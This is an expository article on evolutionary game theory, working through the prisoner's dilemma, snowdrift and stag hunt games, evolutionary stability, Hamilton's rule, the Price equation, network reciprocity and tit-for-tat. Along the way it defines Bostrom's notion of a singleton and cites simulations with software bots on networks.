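# Whether selection favours cooperation or separateness among agents

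## The question and the basic models

Evolutionary game theory is the mathematical study of populations whose members affect one another's success and in which successful behaviours spread. John Maynard Smith and George Price introduced it into biology in the 1970s, and economists and philosophers have since adopted it. The agents can be bacteria, birds, firms or computer programs. They need not be clever, as long as they act and some process copies the successful ones.

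Suppose a thousand agents live off the same limited supply of food, money or computing time. They meet in pairs, and each agent gains or loses a little in each meeting. Now and then an agent disappears and is replaced by a copy of another, and agents that have done well are copied more often. The question is what remains after a very long time. The survivors might help one another, exploit one another or keep apart, or they might have merged into something that acts as a single agent.

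In this setting, cooperation and defection are defined by what an agent does, whatever its motive. An agent cooperates when it bears a cost c that gives another agent, or a group, a larger benefit b. It defects when it takes the benefits that others provide and contributes nothing.

Separateness means that agents keep their own interests and act on them, which they can do in three ways. They can free ride by defecting among cooperators. They can refuse to interact and live on whatever they can get alone. Or they can deal with others, even generously, without merging, so that each keeps its own decisions and its own chance of leaving copies. An agent can therefore be both cooperative and separate, as when two farmers help each other with every harvest but each still runs their own farm.

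### Payoffs and the replicator equation

Suppose each agent always cooperates or always defects. A meeting then has four possible payoffs, each with a standard letter in game theory. Two cooperators each get R (the reward). A cooperator who meets a defector gets S (the sucker's payoff), while the defector gets T (the temptation). Two defectors each get P (the punishment).

Let x be the share of cooperators, and let agents meet at random. A cooperator then earns Rx + S(1 − x) on average, and a defector earns Tx + P(1 − x). The standard model of what happens next is the replicator equation, which Traulsen and Hauert (2008), in *Stochastic evolutionary game dynamics*, give in its general form: a strategy's share grows at a rate equal to that share times the gap between the strategy's payoff and the population average. The average includes the cooperators themselves, so their lead over it is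 only (1 − x) times their lead over defectors. Substituting the payoffs gives

dx/dt = x(1 − x)[(R − T)x + (S − P)(1 − x)]

The factor x(1 − x) scales the speed of change. It is zero when all agents behave alike, because there is then no different behaviour to copy, and largest when they are evenly split. The square bracket is the cooperator's average payoff minus the defector's. Its first term is R − T, the gain or loss from cooperating rather than defecting with a cooperator, weighted by how often an agent meets one. Its second term is S − P, the corresponding gain or loss with a defector, weighted by how often an agent meets one.

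"Growth" here covers two processes. In one, agents reproduce at a rate proportional to their payoff, and their offspring inherit the strategy. In the other, nobody is born or dies, but agents look at others and switch to a strategy with a higher payoff, with a probability proportional to the gain they expect. Traulsen and Hauert point out that both lead to the same equation. Other imitation rules, such as switching to any better strategy regardless of how much better it is, lead to different equations. The shared equation also assumes a very large population, random meetings and no new strategies, so a strategy that dies out never returns.

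Only the sign of the bracket decides the direction of change. As x rises from 0 to 1 the bracket moves in a straight line from S − P to R − T, so it can cross zero at most once, and this leaves few possible results:

- If both differences are negative, defection takes over from any starting point. If both are positive, cooperation does.
- If S − P is positive and R − T negative, each strategy does better when it is rare, and the two coexist.
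- If S − P is negative and R − T positive, each does better when it is common, and the winner depends on the starting shares.

The crossing point, if there is one, is x* = (P − S)/(R − S − T + P). The population settles at x* under coexistence, and x* is the tipping point when the outcome depends on the starting shares. If R = T and S = P, selection does not change the shares.

Three games with small numbers cover the cases that matter most.

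| Game | R | S | T | P | R − T | S − P |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma (b = 3, c = 1) | 2 | −1 | 3 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Snowdrift game (b = 4, c = 2) | 3 | 2 | 4 | 0 | −1 | 2 |
| Stag hunt | 4 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 1 | −3 |

### The prisoner's dilemma

In this version of the prisoner's dilemma, a cooperator gives up 1 unit of payoff so that its partner gains 3. A defector keeps that unit whatever its partner does, so the payoff difference in the bracket is −1 for every x, and the equation simplifies to dx/dt = −x(1 − x). If cooperators start at 99% of the population, their share falls to one half after 4.6 units of time and to 1% after 9.2. The average payoff in the population is 2x, so it falls from nearly 2 towards 0. This can happen because selection depends on how agents' payoffs compare with one another, not on their total.

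With general values the bracket is −c. The benefit b has dropped out, so raising it from 3 to 3,000 would not help cooperators survive. It drops out because agents meet at random, so cooperators and defectors meet cooperators equally often and receive the same benefits, but only cooperators bear the cost. Doebeli and Hauert (2005), in *Models of cooperation based on the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Snowdrift game*, conclude that any mechanism that rescues cooperation here must make cooperative acts benefit cooperators more often than chance would. This is usually called assortment.

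### The snowdrift game

Some help also benefits the helper. EvoLudo, a website of tutorials on evolutionary games, gives the example of two drivers trapped by a blizzard on either side of a snowdrift. Each can shovel or stay in the warm car, and both get home if at least one shovels. Suppose getting home is worth 4 points to each driver and shovelling takes away 2, or 1 each if they share the work. A driver then does better to shovel if the other stays put (2 rather than 0), but to stay put if the other shovels (4 rather than 3).

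The equation becomes dx/dt = x(1 − x)(2 − 3x), which has a stable equilibrium at x = 2/3. Cooperators earn more than defectors and increase when their share is below two thirds, and they earn less and decline when it is above. Doebeli and Hauert's general formula for the equilibrium share, 1 − c/(2b − c), gives the same value. Cooperation persists in this model without relatives, memory or punishment. Yeast cells that secrete a costly enzyme to release food may be an example.

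When two thirds of the population shovel, both strategies earn 8/3, or about 2.67, which is less than the 3 each that a population of shovellers would earn. For this reason Doebeli and Hauert class the game as a social dilemma, although defecting is not the better choice against every opponent. If the labour outweighs what getting home is worth to one driver alone, but not what it is worth to both together, the payoffs become a prisoner's dilemma again and the cooperators disappear.

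### The stag hunt

The third game comes from Rousseau, and *The Stag Hunt* (Skyrms, 2001) treats it as a model of the social contract. Two hunters who go after a stag together get 4 each, but a hunter who tries it alone gets nothing. A hunter who goes after hare gets 3 whatever the other does. Hunting hare exploits nobody, so separateness in this game means staying out of the joint hunt.

With these payoffs dx/dt = x(1 − x)(4x − 3), so the tipping point is at three quarters. A population with 80% stag hunters moves to all stag, while one with 70% moves to all hare, even though everyone would be better off if they all hunted stag. Hunting stag is risky because a lone stag hunter gets nothing. Someone who thinks their partner is equally likely to hunt either animal does better with the hare, which yields 3 against an average of 2 for the stag. Game theorists call such a strategy risk dominant.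 In a two-strategy game, the risk-dominant strategy also has the larger range of starting points that lead to it.

### Evolutionary stability

Animals of one species rarely injure each other seriously in contests, and biologists often explained this as being for the good of the species. *The Logic of Animal Conflict* (Maynard Smith and Price, 1973) used game theory and computer simulation to show that restraint can benefit the individual animal. This work produced the concept of an evolutionarily stable strategy (ESS), which no rare alternative can invade once the whole population uses it.

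The exact definition, as Pires (2024) sets it out in *The evolution of multiplayer cooperation and complex social behaviour*, has two parts. Write E[p, q] for the average payoff of strategy p against strategy q. Then p is an ESS if, for every other strategy q,

1. E[p, p] ≥ E[q, p], and
2. if the two are equal, E[p, q] > E[q, q].

The first part covers a rare invader, which meets almost only residents. The second part breaks ties using the few meetings in which one partner is an invader.

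In the prisoner's dilemma, defection is an ESS because a defector earns 0 against another defector while a cooperator earns −1. Cooperation is not an ESS. The stag hunt has two ESSs, and the definition does not determine which one a population will reach. In the snowdrift game, the ESS is to shovel with probability 2/3, and neither pure strategy is an ESS. Every strategy earns 8/3 against this resident strategy, so stability depends on the second part of the definition, which compares how residents and invaders do against invaders. If an invader shovels with probability q, the resident earns 3(2/3 − q)² more than the invader does in these meetings, which is positive for every q other than 2/3. Counting acts of shovelling cannot distinguish a population in which two thirds of the agents always shovel and the rest never do from one in which every agent shovels with probability 2/3.

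### Chance in small populations

The replicator equation has no luck in it. In a real population an agent can die before its good strategy pays off, and the smaller the population, the more such accidents weigh. The usual model is the Moran process. At each step one agent, picked with probability proportional to its fitness, produces a copy, and the copy replaces an agent picked at random, so the population size N stays constant. Without mutation, sooner or later everyone has the same strategy. Biologists call that event fixation, and they ask how probable it is that a single newcomer's strategy reaches it:

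ρ = 1 / (1 + Σₖ Πᵢ gᵢ/fᵢ)

Here fᵢ and gᵢ are the fitnesses of the new and old strategies when i agents use the new one. The product runs over i from 1 to k, and the sum over k from 1 to N − 1. If the two strategies are always equally fit, every ratio is 1 and ρ = 1/N. Selection favours a newcomer's takeover if ρ is above this benchmark and opposes it if ρ is below.

In the prisoner's dilemma above, selection works against a lone cooperator much more strongly in a large population than in a small one. Suppose fitness is e to the power of 0.1 times the payoff, which keeps fitness positive even when payoffs are negative and makes selection fairly weak. One cooperator among nine defectors then takes over with a probability of about 5%, half the 10% expected without selection. One defector among nine cooperators takes over about 17% of the time. If new strategies appear only rarely, the population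 spends about 3.3 times as long in all-defection as in all-cooperation. In a population of a hundred, a lone cooperator's chance of taking over drops to about 4 in a million, compared with 1 in 100 without selection.

Cooperators also do worse in small groups, an effect the equation leaves out. No agent can be its own partner, so a cooperator has one fewer cooperator to meet than a defector has. This widens the payoff gap between them from c to c + b/(N − 1), which for ten agents is 1.33 instead of 1. The benefit b now adds to the defectors' advantage because, in a small group, an agent that helps another is helping a competitor.

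*Emergence of cooperation and evolutionary stability in finite populations*, by Nowak, Sasaki and colleagues, shows that in the stag hunt, a lone newcomer's chance of taking over exceeds 1/N if selection is weak, the population is large and the tipping point is below one third. Skyrms's stag hunt does not meet the last condition, because its tipping point is three quarters. If the shared stag were worth 10, the tipping point would be 3/10, and by the paper's formula selection would favour a single stag hunter replacing hare hunting in any population of more than eleven. Hare hunting is an ESS in both versions. Nowak and colleagues conclude that the classical test is neither necessary nor sufficient in small populations, and necessary but not sufficient in large ones. Such takeovers remain unlikely in large populations, because for any fixed strength of selection the newcomer's chance shrinks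 to zero as the population grows.

Chance can also move a population from hunting stag to hunting hare, or back. Skyrms reports that, given unlimited time, a population with small chance disturbances spends almost all of it hunting hare, because switching from stag to hare takes fewer accidents than switching back.

In a finite snowdrift population, one strategy must eventually disappear, but Traulsen and Hauert note that the average time until this happens grows exponentially with population size and selection strength. In a large population, the two strategies can therefore coexist for longer than any period of practical interest.

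### Three meanings of "one winner"

A claim that competition ends with a single winner can mean three things. One strategy may reach fixation, so that all agents follow the same rule. One lineage may reach fixation, so that all agents descend from a single ancestor. Or one decision-maker may remain, with nobody able to overrule it.

A strategy can fix in a population without any one lineage fixing, and a lineage can fix without any one strategy fixing. In a population founded by a thousand defectors, one strategy has already fixed, but there are a thousand lineages. As Nowak, Tarnita and Antal (2010) point out in *Evolutionary dynamics in structured populations*, one of several equally fit types in a finite population eventually takes over by chance alone. Every agent will therefore eventually descend from one of the original thousand, with no change in behaviour. A lineage can also take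 over the whole population and split into cooperators and defectors through mutation. Under imitation, a strategy can spread to everybody without any births.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the word "singleton" for the third meaning. Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, defines it as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. Its powers include preventing any threat to its own existence and supremacy, from inside or outside, and controlling the major features of its domain, such as taxation and the division of territory. His examples include a democratic world republic, a dictatorship and a superintelligent machine. A world government on Earth would not qualify if independent space colonies were within reach.

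When a thousand pure cooperators play the prisoner's dilemma, one strategy has fixed and everyone cooperates, but there are still a thousand agents, each with its own payoff and its own choice. If one switches to defection, it earns 3 while the others earn about 2, its copies spread, and nobody has the power to stop it. The population lacks the defining feature of a singleton, which is the ability to suppress threats from within. A thousand defectors are just as uniform and even further from having a common will. To become one agent, the cooperators would have to lose most of their conflicts of interest, as the cells of an animal body have.

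A singleton has a single decision-maker, but it can contain agents with different strategies. Bostrom writes that it "need not be monolithic" and could include a great variety of agents pursuing their own goals, as a liberal state does. He adds that a superintelligent singleton might even use evolutionary algorithms to increase its internal diversity.

He also treats universal agreement as a single decision-maker, and so a singleton, if all advanced cultures have come to hold the same values, or if a single moral code enforces itself because its followers favour one another and can detect non-followers. The thousand cooperators do not meet even this broader definition. They share a rule of behaviour, but the rule includes no monitoring or penalty, and each agent still succeeds or fails separately. Whether selection can supply these missing parts depends on who meets whom, what agents remember,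 and whether they can leave or punish a partner.

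## Cooperation among relatives, neighbours and groups

Cooperators in the prisoner's dilemma need assortment, meaning that their help must reach other cooperators more often than it would by chance. Family ties, fixed neighbours and competition between groups can all provide it.

### Hamilton's rule

Suppose that with probability r an agent's partner uses the same strategy as the agent itself. With probability 1 − r the partner is a random member of the population, in which a share x cooperates. The average payoffs are then

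- for a cooperator: b[r + (1 − r)x] − c
- for a defector: b(1 − r)x
- the difference between them: rb − c

Under Hamilton's rule, cooperation spreads when rb > c, where r is the relatedness between the helper and the recipient, b is the reproductive success the recipient gains, and c is the reproductive success the helper loses. William Hamilton proposed the rule in the 1960s to explain why animals help their relatives.

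With b = 3 and c = 1, the threshold is r = 1/3. Full siblings have an r of 1/2, so help between them spreads, and cooperators who start at 1% of the population reach 99% after 18.4 units of time. Half-siblings have an r of 1/4, so help between them dies out, though more slowly than among strangers. Cousins have an r of 1/8, so help between them would spread only if b exceeded 8. Among relatives, the size of b affects whether cooperators survive, which it did not under random meetings.

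Subtracting one payoff from the other also shows that r is a cooperator's chance of having a cooperative partner minus a defector's chance of having one. Common descent can create this difference. The cells of an animal body, for example, have an r of 1 because they descend from a single egg. But r measures how alike partners are in strategy, whatever the cause, and it is negative if agents meet partners with the opposite strategy more often than they would by chance.

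The simple rule assumes that costs and benefits add up, so an act of help is worth the same b whoever receives it. The stag hunt violates this assumption, because joining the hunt is worth nothing to a partner who has gone after hare. Textbook derivations usually also assume that each gene has a small effect on fitness and that genes do not alter each other's effects.

Waibel, Floreano and Keller (2011), in *A Quantitative Test of Hamilton's Rule for the Evolution of Altruism*, checked how much these assumptions matter. They used simulated robots because b and c are very hard to measure in living animals. In each group, eight small wheeled robots pushed food items towards a white wall. A neural network steered each robot, and its 33 connection strengths served as the robot's genes. One output of the network determined whether a robot kept the reward for a delivered item or gave it up so that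 the other seven could share a different reward. The experimenters set c and b through the sizes of these rewards, and set relatedness by cloning some members of each group. They tested every combination of five levels of relatedness and five values of c/b, running 20 populations of 200 groups for 500 generations in each case.

Sharing became common in every treatment where r was above c/b and stayed close to zero where r was below it. Where the two were equal, about half the items were shared, as in the random first generation, and populations differed from one another more than ten times as much as in the other treatments. This pattern is expected when only chance is at work.

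The rule held even though the robots' genes violated the usual assumptions. In the two treatments the team examined more closely, a single moderate mutation changed a robot's foraging performance by more than a quarter in over 40% of cases, and in nearly 60% of cases its effect depended on another gene. But the experiment was designed with additive payoffs, so it could not show what happens when help is worth more to some recipients than to others.

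Another simulation, *Evolutionary robotics simulations help explain why reciprocity is rare in nature*, paired each robot with either a clone or a random partner. Clones evolved to help each other often. Robots with unrelated partners helped less often than they would have by accident, so they had evolved to avoid helping.

There is less evidence from wild animals. Hatchwell, Gullett and Adams (2014), in *Helping in cooperatively breeding long-tailed tits*, note that few studies had tested the rule in vertebrates that raise young cooperatively. They found that, in the tits they studied, feeding other birds' chicks lowered the helpers' own survival.

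### The Price equation

In 1970, three years before his paper with Maynard Smith on animal contests, George Price published a general way to account for evolutionary change. Let xᵢ be 1 if agent i cooperates and 0 if it defects, and let wᵢ be the number of copies it leaves. Then the change Δx in the share of cooperators satisfies

w̄ Δx = Cov(wᵢ, xᵢ) + E(wᵢ Δxᵢ)

where w̄ is the average number of copies. The covariance is positive if cooperators leave more copies than defectors do. The last term covers differences between agents and their copies, such as mutations, and it is zero if copying is exact. In words, a trait becomes more common to the extent that agents with the trait leave more copies, plus any change that happens in copying.

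In a population of equally large groups with exact copying, the covariance splits into two parts. If W and X are a group's average number of copies and its share of cooperators,

w̄ Δx = Cov(W, X) + E[Cov(wᵢ, xᵢ) within each group]

The term with capital letters measures selection between groups, and it is positive if groups with more cooperators grow faster. The other term measures selection within groups, and it is negative if defectors do better than the cooperators around them.

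In a simple example, there are two groups of 100 agents. Each agent leaves 2 copies of itself plus 3 times the share of cooperators in its group, but helping reduces a cooperator's total by 1.

| | Group A | Group B | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperators before | 80 of 100 | 20 of 100 | 100 of 200 (50%) |
| Copies per cooperator | 3.4 | 1.6 | |
| Copies per defector | 4.4 | 2.6 | |
| Cooperators after | 272 of 360 (75.6%) | 32 of 240 (13.3%) | 304 of 600 (50.7%) |

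The share of cooperators falls within both groups but rises in the population as a whole, because group A grows faster. Selection between groups contributes 0.18 and selection within groups contributes −0.16. Their sum, 0.02, equals the average number of copies (3) multiplied by the increase in the cooperators' share of the population (0.0067).

Hamilton's rule gives the same answer. The average cooperator lives in a group that is 68% cooperators and the average defector in one that is 32% cooperators, so r is 0.36 and rb − c is 0.08, just above zero. In cases like this one, "kin selection" and "group selection" are two ways of calculating the same result. The Price equation is an identity that holds for any population, so it cannot predict whether groups will stay different enough for cooperation to last. If these two groups simply kept growing, defectors would eventually take over both.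 For cooperation to last, new groups with many cooperators have to keep forming, for instance when existing groups split or a few founders start new ones.

### When relatives compete with each other

In the example, group A's extra offspring all survive. If each group instead had room for only 100 agents in the next generation, group A's faster growth would have no effect, and the overall share of cooperators would drop to 44.4%.

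This matters in nature because animals and microbes that stay near their birthplace live among relatives but also compete with them for food and space. The biologist Steven Frank extended Hamilton's rule with a number a, the proportion of competition that is local. One way to write the extended rule is

rb − c > ar(b − c)

An act of help adds b − c offspring to the neighbourhood, but a fraction a of them displace the offspring of neighbours, who are related to the helper by r. With b = 3, c = 1 and r = 1/2, help spreads only if less than half of the competition is local. If all of it is local, selection opposes help however large the benefit, unless r is 1, when it neither favours nor opposes help.

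Ashleigh Griffin, Stuart West and Angus Buckling tested this in 2004 with *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*, a bacterium that infects the lungs of people with cystic fibrosis. When iron is scarce, the bacteria release molecules called siderophores, which bind iron so that cells can absorb it. Making siderophores takes resources a cell could otherwise use to grow, and any nearby cell can use them. The team mixed a strain that makes the main siderophore with a mutant that does not. The mutant grew better than the producer when iron was plentiful. When iron was scarce, the mutant reached higher densities with producers present than without them.

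Each experimental population consisted of 12 tubes and started with equal numbers of the two strains. The experimenters founded each tube from one clone for high relatedness, or from two for low relatedness. For relatively global competition, they pooled all the tubes and picked the next founders at random, so tubes with more growth contributed more founders. For local competition, every tube contributed the same number. They ran each of the four combinations four times, for about 42 bacterial generations.

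Producers did better with high relatedness and with global competition, and relatedness mattered less when competition was local. They increased significantly only in the treatment that combined high relatedness with global competition. Of the other three treatments, the mutants increased in two, and the third showed no significant change. Relatedness, the scale of competition and their interaction accounted for 94% of the variation in the producers' final share. The experimenters chose who lived with whom, so the result supports the theory's account of selection but does not show how often natural populations provide such favourable conditions.

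### Groups that split and die

A model needs some process that keeps producing cooperative groups. In Traulsen and Nowak (2006), *Evolution of cooperation by multilevel selection*, that process is splitting. Offspring join their parent's group, and a group that reaches a maximum size n can split in two. Another group then disappears, which keeps the number of groups at m. Groups of cooperators grow faster and so split more often. Selection favours a lone cooperator's takeover of the whole population if

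b/c > 1 + n/m

The formula reflects two contests. A lone cooperator must first take over its own group, where defectors have an advantage of c + b/(n − 1), which is larger in smaller groups. Its group must then replace all the others, and here cooperative groups have an advantage of b − c. Under weak selection, each advantage counts in proportion to the number of rivals, so selection favours cooperation when (m − 1)(b − c) exceeds (n − 1)c + b. This rearranges to b/c > 1 + n/(m − 2), which is nearly the published condition when there are many groups. With a hundred groups, b = 3 and c = 1, selection favours cooperation in groups of up to about 200 members.

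The formula assumes that groups split rarely, so each group has usually become all cooperators or all defectors before it divides. Members of such a group are as alike as clones, which is why many biologists regard the model as a case of kin selection. The formula also leaves out migration, which would carry defectors into cooperative groups. *The cancellation effect at the group level* points out that existing models of group selection also assume that every group competes equally with every other. If groups compete mainly with neighbours that recently split off from them, part of the advantage of cooperation can cancel out, as it does among bacteria that compete locally.

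### Neighbours on a network

Agents can also interact with a fixed set of neighbours. Ohtsuki, Hauert and colleagues (2006), in *A simple rule for the evolution of cooperation on graphs*, placed each agent on a node of a network with k neighbours. A cooperator pays c for every neighbour, and each neighbour receives b. At each step a random agent dies, and its neighbours compete to fill the empty place with a copy of themselves, with chances proportional to their fitness. If selection is weak and the population is much larger than k, selection favours cooperation when

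b/c > k

Copies settle next to their parents, so cooperators tend to sit beside cooperators. When a cooperator and a defector sit on either side of an empty place, the cooperator therefore has, on average, one more cooperative neighbour than the defector, not counting the empty place. It gains an extra b from that neighbour but loses ck by helping.

With b = 3 and c = 1, selection therefore favours cooperation on a ring, where everyone has two neighbours, but not on a square grid, where everyone has four. Ohtsuki and colleagues tested the rule on several kinds of network, with a million simulated runs per setting. The rule matched the simulations well, although b/c sometimes had to be somewhat higher than k, especially in small populations and where some agents had many more neighbours than others.

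Small changes in how agents replace one another can determine whether selection favours cooperation. If agents consider keeping their own strategy as well as copying a neighbour's, the condition becomes b/c > k + 2, so the ring no longer supports cooperation when b/c is 3. If an agent first reproduces and its offspring then replaces a random neighbour, selection never favours cooperation. The competing cooperator and defector are then neighbours, so the defector benefits from the cooperator, which cancels the cooperator's advantage of having one more cooperative neighbour elsewhere.

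The number k has the same role as 1/r in Hamilton's rule, so having fewer neighbours is like having closer relatives. Real ties also differ in strength, and someone with two hundred acquaintances may deal mostly with three of them. In *Evolutionary games on isothermal graphs*, Allen, Lippner and Nowak (2019) extended the analysis to networks with ties of different strengths, provided that the strengths add up to the same total for every agent. An "effective degree", or effective number of neighbours, then summarises the network's influence.

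In *On the optimal integration of intelligent agents into network systems*, Fu, Chen and Christakis (2026) asked what happens if software agents occupy some of the nodes. In their main model these bots follow a fixed rule and nobody copies them. Neutral bots give their neighbours nothing, while reciprocating bots cooperate with cooperators and defect against defectors. With b = 3, c = 1 and four neighbours, selection favours cooperation among the other agents once reciprocating bots occupy more than 11% of the nodes, or neutral bots more than 33%.

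A bot that does nothing can help because it takes up a place that another agent would have filled, which leaves the remaining agents with fewer neighbours who matter. At the 33% threshold, two thirds of the places hold ordinary agents. An ordinary agent next to another one therefore has an average of three ordinary neighbours, made up of that one and two of the other three. Three is also the value of b/c, so the network rule puts the threshold at exactly this point.

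Beyond a certain point, adding bots reduces cooperation, because they separate cooperators from one another and block the spread of cooperation. In the main simulations, which had 800 nodes, four neighbours each and a b/c of 3.5, cooperation peaked when bots occupied 40% to 50% of the nodes. For these settings, the paper's formula gives a long-run cooperation level of 42% without bots, about 55% with 40% neutral bots and 78% with 40% reciprocating bots. The formula assumes weak selection and random placement, and becomes unreliable when bots outnumber the other agents. Fu and colleagues also ran small simulations with bots based on large language models and again found a threshold and an optimum. No people took part, and humans may respond differently because they do not simply copy successful neighbours.

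### Where neighbours make cooperation harder

Keeping the same neighbours does not always help cooperators. Hauert and Doebeli found in 2004 that placing the snowdrift game on a grid often leaves fewer cooperators than random meetings do, and sometimes none. In the prisoner's dilemma, according to EvoLudo, cooperators on a grid survive in compact clusters, where defectors can exploit only those at the edge. In the snowdrift game, each agent's best move is the opposite of its partner's, which works against large blocks of cooperators. A picture in Science News' *Generous Players* shows them forming thin tendrils instead, with defectors close by on either side. The size of the effect depends on how agents copy their neighbours, and in some versions of the snowdrift game the grid helps cooperators.

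Cooperation between species poses another difficulty because the agents that receive help do not compete with the helper. Hauert and Szabó, in *Spontaneous symmetry breaking of cooperation between species*, modelled this in 2024 with two grids, one for each species. Cooperators put themselves at a disadvantage by helping nearby members of the other species, but they compete for space only with their own. A cluster of cooperators can therefore last only if a matching cluster occupies the same place on the other grid.

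When helpers lose a lot relative to what recipients gain, defection takes over in both species. As this relative loss falls, cooperators appear in equal numbers in both. But as their share approaches one half, one species ends up with more cooperators than the other, although the rules are identical for both. Reducing the relative loss further widens the gap. EvoLudo's *Mutualisms* also describes bursts in which both species defect when the relative loss is very small. In this model, better conditions for cooperation can therefore leave one species doing most of the helping. The simulations cannot show whether the same thing happens between real species, such as plants and their pollinators.

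### Tags and favouritism between groups

Agents can also use a visible mark, or tag, to recognise which others to help. In biologists' standard thought experiment, a gene gives its bearer a green beard and makes it help others with green beards. Help then reaches other carriers of the gene even if they are otherwise unrelated. The arrangement is fragile because a mutant that grows the beard but helps nobody receives help without giving any. Recognition can also lead to violence. In red fire ants, workers kill queens that lack a particular gene.

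Ross Hammond and Robert Axelrod studied tags in a computer simulation published in 2006. Each agent had one of four colours and two inherited rules, one for neighbours of its own colour and one for neighbours of other colours. It could therefore help everyone, nobody, only its own colour or only the others. Helping lowered an agent's chance of reproducing by 1 percentage point and raised the neighbour's by 3, and offspring settled next to their parents. About three quarters of the agents ended up helping only their own colour, compared with the quarter expected without selection.

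Hammond and Axelrod concluded that favouritism can sustain costly cooperation among agents with very little intelligence. *The Geography of Ethnocentrism* disputes this, because more cooperation evolves when the model has no groups. The results also depend on the model's assumptions about geography. A likely explanation is that cooperation arises because offspring stay close to their parents, so neighbours are often relatives, and agents can then use colour to withhold help from neighbours who are less likely to be relatives. If so, cooperation would have evolved without the colour tags, and their effect is to add separateness between groups.

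Hamilton's rule can even favour harming outsiders. Relatedness is measured against the population average, so agents that are more alike than average within their groups must be less alike than average across groups. In the example with two groups of 100, relatedness is 0.36 within a group and −0.36 between them. An act that lowers the actor's fitness by 1 and that of a member of the other group by 3 then satisfies the rule as well as an act that lowers the actor's fitness by 1 and raises that of a member of its own group by 3, because the relatedness and the effect on the recipient are both negative and their product is positive. Biologists call this spite. Selection favours it here because there is only one rival group, and weakening that group helps the actor's own. With ten equally large groups and the same relatedness within each, the average relatedness to outsiders is only −0.04, so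 selection would favour the act only if the harm to the outsider were more than 25 times the actor's own loss.

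## Cooperation through repeated interaction

An agent that meets the same partner again can make its help depend on what the partner did last time. Help then goes mostly to agents that help back, even if partners are unrelated and meet at random. The biologist Robert Trivers described this mechanism, now called direct reciprocity, in 1971.

### Tit-for-tat and the chance of another round

Suppose two agents play the prisoner's dilemma and, after each round, play again with probability δ. A game then lasts 1/(1 − δ) rounds on average, or ten rounds when δ is 0.9. The simplest reciprocal strategy is tit-for-tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the partner's previous move. With b = 3, c = 1 and δ = 0.9, an agent earns the following average totals per game.

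| Agent's strategy | Against tit-for-tat | Against constant cooperation | Against constant defection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | 20 | 20 | −1 |
| Constant cooperation | 20 | 20 | −10 |
| Constant defection | 3 | 30 | 0 |

Two tit-for-tat players earn (b − c)/(1 − δ) each. A defector who meets one of them gets b in the first round and nothing afterwards. Tit-for-tat therefore resists constant defection when (b − c)/(1 − δ) > b, which rearranges to

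δ > c/b

This is Hamilton's rule with δ in place of r. With b = 3 and c = 1, reciprocity can hold if the chance of another round is above one third.

Defectors are also stable, because a lone tit-for-tat player among them loses 1 in the first round of each game and gains nothing later. Repetition has turned the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt, in which tit-for-tat spreads only if it makes up more than 1/18, or about 6%, of the population. A little assortment lets it spread even when rare. If a rare tit-for-tat player meets another with probability r, it earns 20r − (1 − r) on average, which exceeds the defectors' 0 when r is above 1/21.

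For repeated interaction to sustain cooperation, the players must not know which round is the last. If they do, both defect in that round because nobody can retaliate afterwards. Cooperating in the round before it then can't secure any later cooperation, so both defect there too, and the same reasoning applies back to the first round.

### Axelrod's tournaments

Around 1980 the political scientist Robert Axelrod invited game theorists to submit programs for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Every program played every other in games of two hundred rounds, and tit-for-tat won (García and van Veelen, 2018, *No Strategy Can Win in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*). It also won a second tournament, whose entrants knew the result of the first. Axelrod attributed its success to four traits: it is never the first to defect, it retaliates, it forgives as soon as the partner cooperates again, and its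 partners can easily work out what it is doing.

Tit-for-tat's tournament victory depended on the scoring and on the other entries. Tit-for-tat never defects more often than its partner, so it can never outscore that partner. It won because it and its partners earned high combined payoffs, and it could not have won a tournament that counted head-to-head victories. *Picking strategies in games of cooperation* (García and Traulsen, 2025) uses the tournament as an example of how much such results depend on the environment.

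### Mistakes

Two tit-for-tat players do badly if they sometimes make mistakes. When one defects by accident, the other copies the defection in the next round, and the two then take turns defecting. A second accident can lead them to mutual defection or back to cooperation. In an endless game with rare accidents, they spend a quarter of the time in each of the four possible outcomes, so each earns an average of (R + S + T + P)/4 per round. With b = 3 and c = 1, this average is 1, half the payoff from unbroken cooperation, however rare the accidents are.

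Generous tit-for-tat avoids long feuds by forgiving a defection with some probability g. An accidental defection between generous players leads to (1 − g)/g further defections on average, or two if g is 1/3. But players who forgive too often can be exploited. A player who defects saves c now and loses b in the next round only if there is a next round and the partner does not forgive. Generous tit-for-tat therefore resists constant defection only while δ(1 − g)b > c. In the example with δ = 0.9, g must stay below 63%.

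Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund simulated this contest in 1992. They started with 99 random strategies that reacted only to the partner's last move, and added one that was almost tit-for-tat. According to *Evolution of cooperation in a particular case* (2015), the strategies closest to constant defection seemed at first to be wiping out everything else. The near-tit-for-tat strategy survived them but then declined, and a generous version took over the whole population. This version almost always returned cooperation and forgave about a third of defections. Júnior, da Silva and Wardil (2014), in *Reactive Strategies*, found that this outcome depends on the version of the replicator equation and on the number of strategies available, with defection winning if there are too many.

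Another successful strategy, win-stay lose-shift, also depends on the player's own last move. The player repeats that move if the partner cooperated and changes it if the partner defected. If two players using this strategy are cooperating and one defects by accident, both defect in the next round and then return to cooperation. The strategy also exploits unconditional cooperators. A player who defects against one by accident earns 3 instead of 2 and keeps defecting.

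Against a constant defector, win-stay lose-shift cooperates every second round, and the defector collects b each time. The strategy therefore resists constant defectors only when δ exceeds c/(b − c), which is 1/2 in the example, compared with 1/3 for tit-for-tat. If b is less than 2c, no value of δ is high enough.

### Drift from reciprocity to defection

Even without mistakes, a weakness of a tit-for-tat population is that unconditional cooperators can spread in it. An unconditional cooperator earns 20 per game, the same as everyone else, because nobody defects and so its failure to retaliate makes no difference. Selection therefore neither removes nor favours it, and the number of unconditional cooperators changes by chance alone, which biologists call neutral drift. In a population of 100, a single unconditional cooperator has a 1 in 63 chance of eventually reaching 63 copies, if no defector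 appears in the meantime.

Those 63 copies affect how well a defector does. If a share y of the population plays tit-for-tat and the rest cooperates unconditionally, a rare defector earns 3y + 30(1 − y) per game, while everyone else earns 20. The defector does better when y is below 10/27, or about 37%. In general, the threshold is c/(bδ).

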